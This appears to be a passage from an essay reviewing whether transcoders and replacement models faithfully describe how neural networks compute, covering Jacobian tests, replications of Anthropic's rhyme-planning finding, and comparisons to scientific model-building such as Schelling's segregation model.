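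In the simplified case the penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Adding such a penalty removed the memorizing feature in Olah's experiment, though it left some other features slightly distorted. He does not recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should ignore.

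*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) tested how well six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models match the Jacobian of the original MLP. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler substitute made from the MLP's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of their match came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

This result is awkward for the method, because the features that correspond best to Gemma's mechanism appear to be those for which researchers did not need a transcoder. The other features may still be real, since the Jacobian is an imperfect measure when features overlap. The result also concerns only per-layer transcoders, not cross-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds did much better than neurons, but they measured how interpretable the parts were and how accurately they rebuilt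 the activations, and these measures can disagree with the Jacobian.

Another approach is to test transcoders on networks whose true features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports one such test, in which the vectors that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Transcoders did better by this measure, but a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so their features matched the true ones only roughly.

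A commenter on the forum post tested a possible remedy for skipped steps on Qwen 3, an open model, by changing the sparsity penalty so that it penalizes each layer separately. The commenter saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

Others avoid substitutes by training the original network to be readable, as Gao and colleagues did with their weight-sparse transformers, so the parts they study belong to the network itself. But a forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits researchers prune from such models may not capture the full computation. It cites earlier cases in which similar pruning extracted working circuits for vision tasks from networks with random weights.

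In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that lets outsiders draw attribution graphs for open models. They can also use it to set features to chosen values and observe the effect on the model's output. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood.

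One of the most discussed findings has held up only in part. The language model Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these features there and added a "green" feature, the final word changed. Doing the same at other positions had no effect. They concluded that Haiku plans its rhymes, though they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

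In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation* repeated the experiment on smaller open models. The intervention curve had the same shape as in the original, but no probe recovered features for planned words at the line break. The paper notes that "getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit" and warns that a steering experiment can seem to succeed when the injected word itself satisfies the measure of success. These results do not refute the claim about Haiku, since smaller models may not plan, but they show that the intervention result alone does not establish the mechanism the graph proposed.

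Other recent work still treats accurate imitation as proof that a replacement model shows how the original works. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) tested replacement models for four open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest replacement ranked the same token first as its original 98.7% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's. However, the paper used prompts for its own tasks, while Anthropic used prompts selected because the original was uncertain about them. The paper infers that poor decomposition cannot explain why it found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest model, but this doesn't follow, because the Boolean transcoder imitated its target perfectly and still left out a step.

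*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model. With all 32 MLPs in question replaced by transcoders, the model produced qualitatively similar images from the same prompts. The paper takes this to show that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The result is evidence that they preserve what the model needs to produce the images, but a circuit is a claim about how the model produces them, which similar output doesn't establish.

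### Does a substitute have to match?

Scientists often learn from models that work quite differently from their targets. Suzuki and Sugawara give the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves if the share of its neighbours that are of its own kind falls below a threshold. Even when the threshold is only about a third, the two kinds can end up in separate areas. Schelling did not claim that the grid resembled a real city, but the model is informative because it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

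Suzuki and Sugawara give a similar role to the Hawk–Dove model in evolutionary biology. The model assumes that animals are equally strong and don't remember earlier fights, which is true of hardly any species. It still shows that restraint in fighting could evolve through selection on individuals, without selection between groups.

A replacement model can be useful in the same way. If someone claimed that no network could add 36 and 59 without carrying, a replacement model that did it would refute the claim, whether or not it resembled Haiku. But Anthropic's researchers want to know how *Haiku* adds, and Schelling's defence does not apply to a claim about one particular system.

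Using a replacement model is more like studying a disease in mice before testing a treatment in people. The substitute supplies hypotheses, and experiments on the target decide between them. Lindsey and colleagues defend their graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses. They say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and see the overall picture within an hour or two. They also think they would not have guessed many of the mechanisms in advance. This is an advantage over causal abstraction, which needs the hypothesis first.

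But biologists have an independent reason to expect a mouse's organs to work like ours, since both species inherited them from common ancestors. A transcoder and its network have no common ancestor. The reason to expect them to have similar parts is that the transcoder was trained to match the network's activations on a wide range of text, and the Boolean example shows how little such a match can guarantee.

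Defenders and critics of replacement models disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ameisen and colleagues admit that a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the one it was trained to imitate. Lindsey and colleagues advise against relying on the method for safety audits, because failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be weak evidence that a model has none. Critics argue that matching outputs and activations are not enough to make a cross-layer graph a reliable description of a network's steps. The evidence supports the critics on this point, but it also supports the coarser claims about Haiku that interventions have tested, such as the claim that it handles the last digit and the size of a sum separately.

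People still disagree about whether an unfaithful mechanism matters if it never leads to a wrong prediction. One commenter on the forum post cares about faithfulness only if it affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The post's author replies that two networks might multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method, and a circuit for one would still misdescribe the other. Most mechanists would side with the author. But the commenter could agree if predictions include the results of interventions, because deleting an intermediate sum from the network that adds repeatedly would cause a different error from the one expected under the school method.
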